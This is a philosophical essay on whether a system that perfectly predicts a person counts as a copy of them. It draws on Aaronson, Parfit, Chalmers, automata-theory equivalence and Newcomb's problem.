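# Functional Equivalence and Copies of Persons: Is a System That Computes What You Would Think a Copy of You?

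## What does it mean to say that a predictor of a person is a copy of that person?

Two systems are functionally equivalent when they do the same job, even if they are made of different materials. A wind-up watch and a quartz watch, for example, both keep time. Philosophers have long asked whether a machine that did everything a brain does would also have a mind. A narrower question is whether a machine that could work out everything a particular person would say, do or think would be a copy of that person.

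In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined "you" in terms of prediction: "'You' are anything that suffices to predict your future behavior." It follows, he wrote, that an outside entity able to predict your behaviour as well as you can would count as another copy of you. He compared this with arithmetic, where a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication, and argued that by the same reasoning "a perfect simulation of you is you."

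A pocket calculator that gives the right product for every pair of numbers is multiplying, just as a child with a pencil is. Many things don't work this way; a computer model of a rainstorm, for example, produces no water. Aaronson in effect groups persons with multiplication rather than rain. On his definition, being a certain person means producing the right outputs for given inputs, so a system that does this lacks nothing needed to be that person.

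Aaronson wanted the definition in order to solve Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a machine has already predicted your choice. Eight years later he returned to the idea in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013), a long essay on physics and free will. He dates the idea to about 2002 and adds that Radford Neal had independently proposed something similar. In the essay he replaces the definition of "you" with the observation that it seems impossible to name any "operational difference", meaning one that some test could detect, between a perfect predictor of your actions and a second instance of you. If two entities both respond to every situation exactly as you would, he asks "by what right" anyone could call one of them the real you and the other a mere model.

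The 2013 version is stricter, since predicting a person in "every situation" is very hard. Read literally, "as well as you could" is a standard that a spouse might meet, because people are often poor at predicting themselves. Neither version requires certainty. Where a choice is partly random, Aaronson requires only that the predictor give the right probabilities, just as a physicist can give the odds that an atom will decay within the hour without knowing whether it will.

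In 2005 Aaronson treated the copy inside the predictor as the clever part of a solution. By 2013 he saw it as a source of trouble, because duplicates of a person raise puzzles about what each of them should expect and how each should choose. He also took seriously the possibility that physics rules out perfect copying of minds. So he claims that such a predictor would be a copy if it existed, but he does not claim that anyone could build one.

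### Some terms

A predictor, as I use the term here, is any system that outputs what a given person will say, do or think in a given situation, by whatever method. One method is simulation, which steps through states that correspond to the person's own. For example, a sailor can get tomorrow's high water from a printed table or from a computer model in which the water level rises minute by minute. Both predict the tide, and the computer model also simulates it. Aaronson doesn't make this distinction. When a reader objected that predicting someone's behaviour might not require a complete emulation of them, Aaronson replied that he was defining a complete emulation as anything that can predict. This definition leaves open how a perfect predictor would have to work.

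Explaining what "copy" means requires the distinction between types and tokens, which the American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced in 1906. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, illustrates it with a note reminding his daughter about her homework, which contains the word "remember" once and "homework" three times. The note has two words if one counts types, which are patterns that can occur many times, and four if one counts tokens, which are the single occurrences. The distinction also applies to minds. Pain is a type of mental state that many people have been in, and the toothache somebody has this afternoon is a token of it.

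To copy something is to make another token of the same type. When we talk of "another copy of you", we therefore treat a person as a type, something like a song, which can have any number of performances. In everyday speech we mostly treat persons as tokens, so a host who invites one person expects one individual to arrive.

A related distinction is between being exactly alike and being one and the same thing. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) illustrates it with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike, which he calls qualitative identity, but they are still two balls. If he paints one of them red, it is no longer like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball, which is numerical identity. English uses "the same" for both, which causes confusion. When people say that a man is "not the same person" after an accident, they mean that his character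 has changed, not that he has died and someone else has taken his place. Parfit says that people who wonder whether they will be alive next year care about numerical identity. He might become a different sort of person after his marriage, but he would still be alive.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain as an example. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and (if no stronger desire gets in the way) wincing or moaning. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity may play that role. If something else played it in a Martian with a silicon brain, the Martian would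 be in pain too.

Aaronson's 2005 definition resembles functionalism, and the two will often appeal to the same people, but the definition mentions only behaviour and the ability to predict it. Functionalists also care about what goes on between input and output, so they could consistently reject the definition. Their predecessors, the behaviourists, tried to explain mental states wholly in terms of dispositions to behave. They had trouble explaining cases such as the skilled actor who reliably shows every sign of pain but feels none, or the person in agony who keeps a straight face. A functionalist can explain both by pointing to other inner states, such as the actor's wish to perform or the sufferer's wish to hide the pain.

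The last term is psychological continuity, which many philosophers think is what keeps a person in existence over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* introduces it through a student who pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying the fine, and as an old woman she remembers her law career but nothing from her youth. If being the same person required direct memory, the old woman would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the student, but the old woman would not be the student, which is impossible. Psychological continuity avoids this problem because it requires only a chain of overlapping links. These can include beliefs, intentions and character traits as well as memories, provided that the later state exists in large part because of the earlier one. For example, most of a person's beliefs persist through a night of dreamless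 sleep. Two strangers who happened to hold all the same opinions would not be psychologically continuous with each other, because neither's opinions caused the other's.

### Three claims in one word

With these terms in hand, "the predictor is a copy of Anna" comes apart into three claims:

1. The system gives Anna's answers.
2. There is a thinker there, with Anna's kind of mind.
3. That thinker is Anna.

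Suppose Anna has shared an office for twenty years with a friend, Ben, who can finish her sentences. He knows that she will send the soup back and which emails will make her swear. On such familiar matters he can give her answers, sometimes before she has thought of them herself. We wouldn't conclude from this that Ben's mind is a copy of Anna's. He uses his own mind and his knowledge of her to predict her replies, and he may be calm when he says "she'll be furious". Still less would we conclude that he is Anna, since she can go home while he stays at his desk.

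A fair objection is that Ben can predict only a small range of things about Anna. He couldn't say what she will dream tonight, or how she would answer a question nobody has ever asked her, while Aaronson is talking about a predictor that is never wrong. In his blog post, Aaronson describes the person's double as running "inside the Predictor's mind", so he would presumably say that a Ben who was right about everything would have a second Anna in his head. The example leaves that possible, but it shows that "gives her answers" and "has her kind of mind" mean different things, so inferring one from the other requires an argument.

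Having Anna's kind of mind is also different from being Anna, just as two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. Suppose a machine scans Anna and builds an exact replica across the room while she watches. Many people would grant that the replica thinks just as she does but deny that it is her. Conversely, being the same person over time does not require giving the same answers. Anna at eight would have answered almost any question differently from Anna at fifty, yet on the ordinary view they are numerically the same person.

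Aaronson's wording moves between these claims. In 2005 he likened the person and the simulated double to Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, two names for one man, which implies numerical identity. Yet in the same post he speaks of "another copy", which suggests one type with two tokens. Under the post he told one reader that the simulated you is actually "the same" person (the quotation marks are his), and told another that the predictor must create another instance of you "at least at the specific moment when you're making the choice". That last remark would allow a copy that lasts only as long as the decision. By 2013 he had dropped the Twain comparison and was writing of two entities, separate in space and time, that share common interests, which is again the language of two tokens.

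He also needs the claim about a thinker. The solution in the blog post depends on asking the person who is choosing how they can know that they aren't the simulated one. The question has a point only if somebody in the simulation can wonder about it. A printed table of Anna's future choices, however accurate, would give her no reason to suspect that she was the table.

### Why the definition appeals

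If two systems respond alike to everything, a man who insists that only one of them is really Anna cannot support his claim with anything either system says or does. He seems to believe in an extra fact that makes no observable difference to their conduct. Aaronson's definition does not require that fact.

In his essay on free will, Aaronson complains that a sceptic can always say that a decision wasn't "really" yours, and that God or an impersonating demon made it. He sees no way to state in observable terms what it would mean for the sceptic to be right. He therefore replaces the unanswerable question with one that science can address, a move he calls a bait-and-switch. The new question must capture enough of the original that nobody could later ignore its answer, and it must be precise enough that one can see what progress on it would look like. His favourite precedent is Alan Turing,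 who in 1950 set aside the question whether machines can think and asked whether a digital computer could pass for human in a typed conversation. Aaronson likewise replaces the question of free will with the question how well outsiders could predict human choices. The 2005 definition treats the question "is that really me?" in much the same way.

Parfit doubted that there are hidden facts about personal identity. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he gives the example of several trees standing together on a hill. Someone who knows about the trees and then learns that there is a copse on the hill learns nothing new about them, only that such a group can be called a copse. Parfit thinks facts about persons are similar. Someone who knew all the facts about the bodies involved, and about how the various mental and physical events are related, would know everything that had happened, and whether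 to say "that is still her" would be a question about words.

But the ordinary facts Parfit relies on include bodies, experiences and the causal relations between them, while Aaronson's 2005 definition is based only on the power to predict behaviour. A reader could agree with Parfit that there is no deep further fact about personal identity and still think that two systems that give identical answers differ in ordinary ways that matter, because different things happen inside them.

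### Why it may be circular

Aaronson admits that his definition "seems circular", but he moves on to its consequences without explaining what makes it seem circular or how to avoid the problem.

Testing whether a machine is Anna by checking whether it predicts her future behaviour is circular, because one must first decide whether the machine is Anna to know which future behaviour is hers. If the machine counts as Anna, its outputs are part of her behaviour and it only has to predict itself; otherwise, it has to predict what the woman will do.

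An older theory, the memory criterion, ran into the same difficulty. It holds that a past person is you if and only if you can now remember an experience that person had. Eighteenth-century critics pointed out that people can remember only their own experiences. To know that someone truly remembers paying a fine, and doesn't just seem to, one must already know that they paid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the common reply is to replace memory with "quasi-memory", which is just like memory except that the experience need not have been one's own. The criterion can then be used to identify which past person someone is without assuming the answer.

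Aaronson can make a similar repair. He can avoid the circularity by defining Anna's behaviour as whatever the human body now sitting in a certain chair does, and calling a machine a copy of Anna if it predicts that behaviour. The repair causes no problem for the claim that the machine gives Anna's answers, since a test of answers needs some target to match and the body will do. The same is true of the claim that the machine has her kind of mind. But the repair does cause a problem for the claim that the machine is Anna, because the definition was meant to spare us from saying which of the two systems is the real one, and the repaired version picks her out by her body before the test begins.

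## When do two systems compute the same thing?

In his comparison with multiplication, Aaronson assumes that we can tell when two things are doing the same calculation. A child and a pocket calculator both multiply 12 by 7 and get 84, but the child remembers her times tables, while the calculator adds repeatedly. Whether they compute the same thing depends on whether we care about their answers, their methods or their working parts. The same is true of Anna and a machine that predicts her, but the difference this choice makes is easier to see in machines simple enough that we can list everything they could ever do.

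### Two machines and a list

Automata theory, the branch of computer science that studies idealised machines, specifies a machine by listing:

- the states it can be in, including the one it starts in
- the inputs it can receive
- the outputs it can produce
- a next-state rule, which gives the state that follows each combination of state and input
- an output rule, which gives the output for each combination of state and input

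A machine's state contains everything the machine retains of its past, so how it reached that state does not affect what it does next.

Ned Block's *What is functionalism?* (1996) uses a two-state machine to explain the functionalist view of mind. The machine receives a string of symbols and reports after each one whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Block's original machine took only 1s. A later revision adds 0s but swaps the two answers to a 0. The rules below correct this and add a four-state machine that counts 1s in a cycle (0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0) and reports whether the count is odd or even.

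| Machine | Current state | If the input is 0 | If the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | E (start) | output "even", stay in E | output "odd", go to O |
| Two-state | O | output "odd", stay in O | output "even", go to E |
| Four-state | C0 (start) | output "even", stay in C0 | output "odd", go to C1 |
| Four-state | C1 | output "odd", stay in C1 | output "even", go to C2 |
| Four-state | C2 | output "even", stay in C2 | output "odd", go to C3 |
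| Four-state | C3 | output "odd", stay in C3 | output "even", go to C0 |

If the input is 1, 1, 0, 1, both machines output "odd, even, even, odd". The two-state machine ends in O and the four-state machine in C3.

A clerk could do the same job with a printed list of every string of up to 20 symbols and the right report beside each. There are two strings of one symbol, four of two, and so on up to 1,048,576 of twenty, so the list has 2,097,150 entries. As each symbol arrives, the clerk writes it down, looks up the whole string so far and reads out the report beside it. He doesn't have to know what the reports are about. Computer scientists call such a list a lookup table.

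### Same answers, same steps, same organisation

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, whatever happens inside. There are infinitely many sequences, so nobody could check the two machines by trying them all, but a short proof does the job. Pair C0 and C2 with E, and pair C1 and C3 with O. The two starting states are then partners. Write h(s) for the partner of state s. For every state s of the four-state machine and every symbol x, the rules satisfy

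next(h(s), x) = h(next(s, x)) and output(h(s), x) = output(s, x).

There are only eight cases to check, four states with two symbols each. Whenever the machines are in partnered states and receive the same symbol, they give the same output and move to partnered states again, so their outputs keep matching as long as they receive the same symbols. The pairing loses information because it maps four states onto two. Someone who knows that the small machine is in E can't tell whether the large one is in C0 or C2.

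The clerk's list agrees with both machines for 20 symbols and has no answer to the twenty-first. Extending it to 30 symbols would take more than two billion entries and would only postpone the failure. (Block's imaginary table of whole conversations has the same limit on a far larger scale.)

Algorithmic equivalence is stricter. It requires two systems to reach the same outputs by the same steps on corresponding representations, so whatever one system stores along the way has a counterpart in the other that changes in the same way. The two counting machines fail this test because one flips a single marker between odd and even, while the other keeps a running count and checks whether it is odd. The clerk doesn't count at all. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 blog post on functional decision theory (which treats a choice as the output of an algorithm), gives the example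 of two sorting algorithms, bubble sort and quicksort. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items and quicksort repeatedly splits the list around a chosen item, but both produce the same sorted list.

Organisational equivalence requires two systems' internal states, and the causal links between those states, to correspond one to one at a stated level of detail. Suppose one engineer builds the four-state machine as a ring of four lamps, where the lit lamp shows the count and each 1 moves the light to the next lamp. Another builds it from two switches that hold the count in binary: off-off, off-on, on-off, on-on. The right-hand switch flips at every 1, and the left-hand switch flips only when the right-hand one turns off. Both devices go through the same count, so they are algorithmically equivalent. They are also organisationally equivalent at the level of whole states, since each lamp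 setting matches one switch setting, but not at the level of parts, since four lamps can't correspond one to one with two switches. Four children in a circle who pass a ball to the next child at each 1 would be equivalent to the lamps at both levels, because each child corresponds to one lamp.

These relations also have other names. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent when only their inputs and outputs match, and strongly equivalent when the underlying process matches too. The philosopher David Chalmers calls a system that matches a person's organisation in fine detail a "functional isomorph" of that person.

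### What tests from outside can show

Suppose one of these devices is in a sealed box, and a tester can only feed in symbols, read the outputs and reset the device to its starting state. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott similarly treat their machines as "black boxes" with a finite number of internal states.

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore worked out much of what such a tester could learn. Two states are distinguishable if some sequence of inputs would produce different outputs from them. A single symbol distinguishes C0 from C1, but no sequence distinguishes C0 from C2. If we merge all the indistinguishable states, we get the smallest machine with the same behaviour, which is unique except for the names of its states. For odd-or-even reports, this is the two-state machine.

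The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, reaches the same result for machines that answer yes or no by comparing input histories. Two histories are equivalent if no continuation would lead to different answers. For a machine that reports whether it has received an odd number of 1s, the strings 1 and 1011 are equivalent because both contain an odd number of 1s. This machine has two classes of history, odd and even, and the number of classes always equals the number of states in the smallest machine that gives the same answers. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite machine can give those answers. For example, a device that reports whether it has received as many 0s as 1s must keep track of a difference that can grow without limit.

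A tester who knows the maximum number of states the box could have needs only finitely many tests to determine its behaviour on every input. If two machines with m and n states ever give different outputs, they do so within m + n − 1 symbols. So if the box has at most four states and gives the right odd-or-even reports on all 32 strings of five symbols, it will give the right reports on strings of any length. Without a limit on the number of states, no finite set of tests is enough. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in other experiments. A tester who stopped at 20 symbols, for example, would mistake the clerk's list for a machine that really tracks odd and even. The *Pragmatic FDT* post recommends trying hard to find an input on which two systems give different outputs and, if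 none turns up, provisionally treating them as equivalent over the range tested.

Even unlimited testing would not reveal what is inside the box. In the device with two switches, the right-hand switch alone determines every report. Someone who tested the box forever would correctly conclude that it behaves like a two-state machine, but would never discover the left-hand switch. Someone who interviewed Anna and her predictor forever and found no difference would be in much the same position. If Anna is a finite machine, the interviewer could work out the smallest machine that gives her answers, but not whether Anna or the predictor is built that way.

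### Inputs that never arrive

Block uses a bucket of water to show why two systems that compute the same thing must agree even on strings that nobody will ever feed in. Someone shouts "one" at the bucket, and later shouts "one" again. We can pair the bucket's physical condition at the first shout with the machine's first state, and the heat it exchanges with its surroundings at that moment with the output "odd". We can then pair its condition and heat exchange at the second shout with the second state and the output "even". If agreement on the actual inputs were enough, these pairings would mean that the bucket had correctly computed whether it had received an odd or even number of 1s.

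But somebody made up the pairing afterwards. Block answers that a real odd-or-even machine must also satisfy counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. If the second input had been a 0, the machine would have done something else, but nothing about the bucket guarantees that it would have changed too. Similarly, a music box that always plays "odd, even, even, odd" gives the right reports for 1, 1, 0, 1, but it would give the same reports for 0, 0, 0, 0.

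A function pairs every possible input with an output, so one run is compatible with any number of functions. Aaronson's 2013 requirement that the predictor respond as you would in every situation is therefore better than requiring only that it succeed over the life Anna happens to lead. A lucky guesser could be right about everything she ever does without knowing what she would have done if she had missed her bus.

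### How much detail counts

Block describes how a small difference in behavior causes trouble for functionalists. In his example, two people stub their toes, and one says "damn" while the other says "darn". Their pains have different effects, so the pains are functionally different. Their desires to avoid pain also differ, because they connect with different pains, and so do the beliefs that interact with those desires. If one follows these connections far enough, two people who differ in one swear word share almost no mental states. Block concludes that functionalists need a coarser way of sorting states.

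If the description is too coarse, though, very different systems count as equivalent. Anna and her dog are equivalent if we describe each only as something that reacts when its toe is hurt.

The *Pragmatic FDT* post treats choosing a level of detail as common sense. On a calculator, every way of typing "2+2=" counts as the same input and every "4" on the display as the same output, even though the atoms in the screen are arranged slightly differently each time. Two systems can also be only partly equivalent. Two negotiators from the same culture may react identically to an insultingly low offer and have nothing else in common. Similarly, Ben, who knows that Anna will send the soup back, matches her only in a small range of situations.

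Whether two systems compute the same thing depends on which inputs and outputs we count and how finely we divide their states. That alone is no reason for scepticism. Whether two people are the same height also depends on how precisely we measure, and the question has a right answer once we choose a precision. Some philosophers have argued that the question about computation has no right answer even after we make these choices.

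### Can a rock run any program?

Hilary Putnam, a founder of functionalism who later turned against it, argued in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary physical object implements every finite machine that has no inputs. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

Putnam argues that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep altering it. We can therefore divide the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages that share no physical state. We call any state from the first, third, fifth or seventh minute "A", and any state from the second, fourth or sixth minute "B". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as a machine that only alternates between two states would. The same method works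 for any other machine without inputs. John Searle made a similar claim in 1990, when he suggested that under the right interpretation his wall was running the word processor WordStar.

If computing were this easy, functionalists would have to accept that rocks have minds, and saying that a predictor computes what Anna computes would be uninformative.

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only a trace, the sequence of states on one particular run. If a machine's rules take it from state A to state B, an object that implements the machine must go from A to B reliably, however it got into A. The rock might have done something else if a cloud had passed over. The machine's rules may also cover states that don't come up on this run, and Putnam doesn't match any states of the rock to those.

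Chalmers then shows that this reply has a limit. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that reliably goes through a series of states) and a dial (a part that stays however it is set, such as a mark on the surface). Each combination of clock reading and dial setting is a different physical state. One dial setting can stand for the actual run, and others for runs that would have started in other states. With these labels, the rock satisfies every counterfactual and implements every machine without inputs. Chalmers accepts this result and attributes it to the machines' lack of inputs. Without inputs, a machine can only follow a fixed course, like a wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life, and he thinks cognition requires the ability to function in more than one way.

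Putnam agreed that a rock cannot implement a machine with inputs and outputs, because the object must at least respond correctly. But he claimed that any object with the right responses implements every machine with those responses. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, since the right behaviour would guarantee the right inner states. Chalmers finds a gap in this argument too, and fills it by requiring the object to have a dial and a record that goes into a different state for every possible history of inputs.

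The string the clerk has written down is such a record. We can label each string with the state that either the two-state or the four-state machine would be in after receiving it, and the labels will follow that machine's rules up to the end of the list. In Chalmers's own example, one machine always outputs 0, while another works out whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. By this standard, the first machine implements the second if it has a dial and a record of its inputs, a result Chalmers calls "quite counterintuitive".

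He also argues for the collapse separately, using the theorem about smallest machines. Any two behaviourally equivalent machines also implement the same smallest machine, just as the four-state counter also implements the two-state one. Suppose a mind depends only on the simplest machine that can produce its behaviour. Then two systems with the same behaviour must have the same kind of mind, which would largely vindicate Aaronson's 2005 definition. Chalmers says functionalists who want to avoid the collapse must either reject that supposition or deny that machines of this sort are the right basis for describing minds.

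Chalmers prefers to change the kind of machine. In the machines considered so far, a state is just a label with no internal structure. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components, and the rules specify how each component depends on the others. An object implements such a machine only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the object and every combination of components would lead to the right result. The device with two switches meets these conditions. If we flipped only the left-hand switch, the device would continue from the new setting as the rules require. The clerk's notepad doesn't meet them, because the page has no separate parts for the left-hand and right-hand digits of the count. A description of a brain with billions of interacting components would impose so many such conditions that hardly anything would meet them by accident.

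Chalmers admits that the account is unfinished. It still allows some absurd cases, such as a system in which every component keeps a record of every other component. With three components, such a system would grow about 5 × 10^47 times larger within 100 steps, so nobody will ever come across one, but he thinks it shouldn't count even in principle. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition but doesn't work out the details. The account may also be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory, so a component may have no fixed place. None of these problems supports the argument about the rock. An object can implement several machines at once, as the switches do, but there is still a fact about which ones it implements.

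Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disagrees about the role of counterfactuals. He defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period any open physical system implements the trace of a machine running a program. This matters if a mind depends only on what actually happens in a system. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection in an idle part of a system changes what the system would have done, but it is hard to believe that this would change the system's experience. The puzzle is serious for computational theories of consciousness, but it is much less of a problem for deciding which function a system computes, because a function covers all inputs and the block may well change the outputs for some of them.

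### The calculator from a foreign land

The philosopher William MacAskill raises a different doubt in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign where we would expect none, and no minus sign where we would expect one. If "–" means there what it means here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates the answer, so the two run different algorithms. But if people in that country write positive four as "–4", the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no fact about which interpretation is right beyond the two physical processes and our ways of reading them.

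Chalmers's conditions don't remove this doubt. Both calculators are reliable and would respond properly to sums that nobody ever enters. The doubt concerns the labels on the outputs, and Chalmers says only that there will generally be some restrictions on those, without specifying them.

One commenter on MacAskill's essay replied that the calculators are "clearly isomorphic", and that we needn't ask whether they are "the same". The *Pragmatic FDT* post develops this idea. Two functions f and g are isomorphic if there are reversible relabellings, p of the inputs and q of the outputs, such that q(f(x)) = g(p(x)) for every input x. For the two calculators, p leaves every input unchanged and q adds or removes the minus sign.

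The researcher Abram Demski, in another comment, conceded that the problem is a big challenge for functional decision theory, but argued that he needs facts about computation anyway. For example, he said that whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on which computations it performs. Denying such facts, as MacAskill does, means giving up the computational view of the mind, but plenty of philosophers would be happy to do that.

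MacAskill also objected that, on most accounts of computation, one physical process can run many algorithms at once, so part of the US economy might happen to match a person's decision-making. The *Pragmatic FDT* post answers that only matches someone could find and use are relevant to a decision, and nobody has proposed one between a brain and the economy.

However, a standard that lets us swap labels freely is so loose that it counts "and" and "or" as the same function. Electronic circuits often contain a component whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. This component computes "and" if high voltage means "true", and "or" if low voltage means "true".

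Suppose a machine answers "no" whenever Anna would say "yes", and "yes" whenever she would say "no". On these questions it is isomorphic to her, and anyone who knows its answers are reversed can use it to predict hers perfectly. But if it took her place in a restaurant, it would send back the soup that she would have eaten. The effects of its words in the restaurant settle how to read them. Similarly, if shopkeepers hand over four coins when the foreign calculator shows "–4", then "–4" means four. MacAskill is right that nothing inside the calculator settles what the display means, but the shopkeepers' habits do.

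How much interpretation is needed depends on what one wants to know. A commenter under *I want to review FDT; are my criticisms legitimate?* argues that a decision theory should recognise when two algorithms are functionally equivalent even if they work differently. That requires interpreting their outputs, whereas comparing their internal workings takes much less interpretation. Someone who opened both calculators would find the same circuits doing the same work up to the point where the sign appears, and wouldn't need to know what the sign meant to anyone.

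## Must a perfect predictor run the person's thoughts?

Two systems can reach the same answers by different steps, so a machine that always predicted Anna correctly might never go through anything like her thoughts. Aaronson's 2005 post contains an argument that the machine would have to go through them. I don't think the argument works logically, but his critics have trouble naming another method that would predict everybody correctly. The argument starts from a puzzle about two boxes.

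### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. In Aaronson's telling, you stand in front of two boxes you can't see into. The first contains either a million dollars or nothing, and the second contains $1,000. You can take only the first box or both, and you keep whatever you find. A predictor forecast your choice before filling the boxes. It put the million in the first box if it predicted you would take only that one, and left the box empty if it predicted you would take both. It has played this game hundreds of times and has never been wrong.

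| | It predicted "first box only" | It predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| You take the first box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers note that people who take one box get $1 million, while people who take both get $1,000. Two-boxers answer that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way taking both pays $1,000 more. Nozick found that almost everyone thinks the answer is obvious, but that people split about evenly between the two choices.

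The puzzle doesn't need a very good predictor. Suppose it is right with probability r, whichever choice you make. People who take one box average 1,000,000r dollars, and people who take both average 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − r). Taking one box averages more whenever r is above 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the same threshold and remarked that it is not very high. A predictor could meet it using your age and what you studied, and nobody would think such a predictor contained a copy of you. Aaronson's argument therefore depends on a predictor far better than the puzzle requires.

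A record of several hundred successes is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A commenter under Aaronson's post pointed out that it supports an accuracy of about 99% but provides little evidence of accuracy beyond 99.9%. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 300 forecasts in a row right, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has about a three-in-four chance.

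### The "you-complete" argument

Aaronson imagines a chooser who resents being predicted. The chooser remembers a summer camp counsellor who once told him off for hiding candy bars under the bed, and he decides to test whether the predictor can follow this train of thought. He counts 27 letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar". Since 27 is odd, and taking only one box would be an odd thing to do, he takes one box.

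To foresee that, the predictor would have to know that this memory would come up, what the camp was called, and that the man would start counting letters. The general argument goes like this:

1. You can rest your choice on any memory, feeling or whim you like.
2. Anyone who reliably predicts the choice must therefore be able to predict whatever you rest it on.
3. Since you could have rested it on anything, they can predict everything else about you too.
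4. A system that can predict everything about you is running a simulation so detailed that it is a copy of you.

Aaronson calls predicting the choice "you-complete", meaning that it is as hard as predicting any other aspect of your behaviour. He takes the idea from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if it belongs to the class and all the others can be converted into it, so that a method for solving it would also solve them. In the comments he gives the example of the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will eventually stop. If you had a machine that solved it, you could also find out whether a program ever enters a particular state. You would rewrite the program so that it stops if it enters that state and otherwise runs forever, then use the machine to check whether the rewritten program stops.

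We can try the same conversion on Anna. To find out whether she was happy at eleven, we get her to resolve to take one box if she was and both if she wasn't. We can then learn the answer from the predictor's forecast.

But we had to change Anna to do this. A machine that solved the halting problem would have to handle every program, including the rewritten one. Newcomb's predictor only has to predict Anna as she walks in, and she has made no such resolution. If she will take one box because she wants a million dollars, a predictor can get her choice right by knowing that she wants the money.

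### Three objections from the comments

One commenter made much the same complaint within hours. He wrote that the predictor only has to forecast which box you will pick, not your inner feelings, and that a small part of your brain might be enough for that. Aaronson replied that you *could* base the decision on any inner feelings or childhood memories you cared about, so anyone able to predict the decision should be able to predict those too.

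This reply works only if "reliably" means that the predictor would have been right however you had gone about deciding. That meaning is reasonable, since a real odd-or-even machine must likewise be able to give the right answer for inputs it never receives. But then hundreds of correct forecasts are poor evidence of reliability, unless a fair number of the players decided in unusual ways, such as by counting letters in the names of summer camps. A predictor could also keep a perfect record by inviting only people who are easy to predict.

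Another commenter doubted the first step, arguing that people have limited powers of computation, even if predictors don't, so it is unreasonable to suppose that someone can base a decision on any aspect of their experience whatsoever. Anna can't review her life in the half hour she has. Aaronson called this a great question and partly conceded the point. He answered that the predictor needs to be just powerful enough to predict how many boxes you will open, along with anything else about you or your surroundings that might affect the choice. The commenter took this to mean that the predictor should know whether you will have spaetzle for dinner, but not necessarily whether you will write an odd or even number of research papers in your lifetime.

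With that concession, how much of a person the predictor must copy depends on how that person chooses. It must copy a great deal of the man who counts letters, but very little of someone who grabs the first box in ten seconds because a million is more than a thousand. Then what the predictor has may resemble Anna no more than Ben's knowledge of her feelings about soup does. If someone decides by phoning a friend, or by looking up a digit in tomorrow's newspaper, the predictor must simulate more than the person. Aaronson accepts this too, and postulates a predictor that can simulate your whole environment.

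The third objection is my favourite. Suppose that Aaronson's solution becomes famous and everybody accepts it. The predictor then only has to check whether a player knows the argument and believes it. (The commenter added that once the predictor expects everyone to take one box, taking both looks like the better choice.) Aaronson joked in reply that predicting is a brutal business in which you can't rest on your laurels. But the objection is a good one, and he is himself an example. Anyone who had read his post could have predicted with some confidence that he would take one box, without knowing anything about his childhood.

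So the claim fails for a single choice between two boxes. It is much more plausible if the predictor has to answer any question about Anna without knowing in advance which one it will be. Aaronson later proposed a test of this kind, the "Prediction Game". As Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* describes it, someone questions you and a computer model of your brain and tries to work out which is human. The model couldn't pass an hour of questions just by knowing that you accept a famous argument. To pass every time, it would need to contain, in some form, everything about you that could ever affect your answers.

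The phrase "in some form" does not specify the method. The information might be in a running simulation, an enormous printed list, or a set of theorems about you. Aaronson defines predicting everything as simulating, so the fourth step still needs an argument.

### Neal's case for simulation

Radford Neal, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, offered one. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) mentions that he wrote a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. He uses Newcomb's problem to warn that in thought experiments we grant a fantastic assumption because it might be true, then reason as though everything else were normal.

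Neal thinks that our frequent success at predicting other people in easy, everyday cases misleads us by making the fantastic assumption in this case look modest. Any part of a person's memories can potentially affect what they do, and for at least some people the choice between the boxes must be hard to foresee. To get those people right, a predictor would need to know almost every detail of their memories and inclinations and work out from these how they would act. He argues that the only plausible way to do this is to measure the relevant aspects of the brain very accurately and simulate the person's mental processes on a very powerful computer.

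Neal allows that some other mechanism might exist. But Nozick had excluded backward causation, so Neal says that anyone who wants us to take the problem seriously as a paradox should at least hint at how the predictor works. That is a fair demand, though it doesn't prove that no other mechanism exists.

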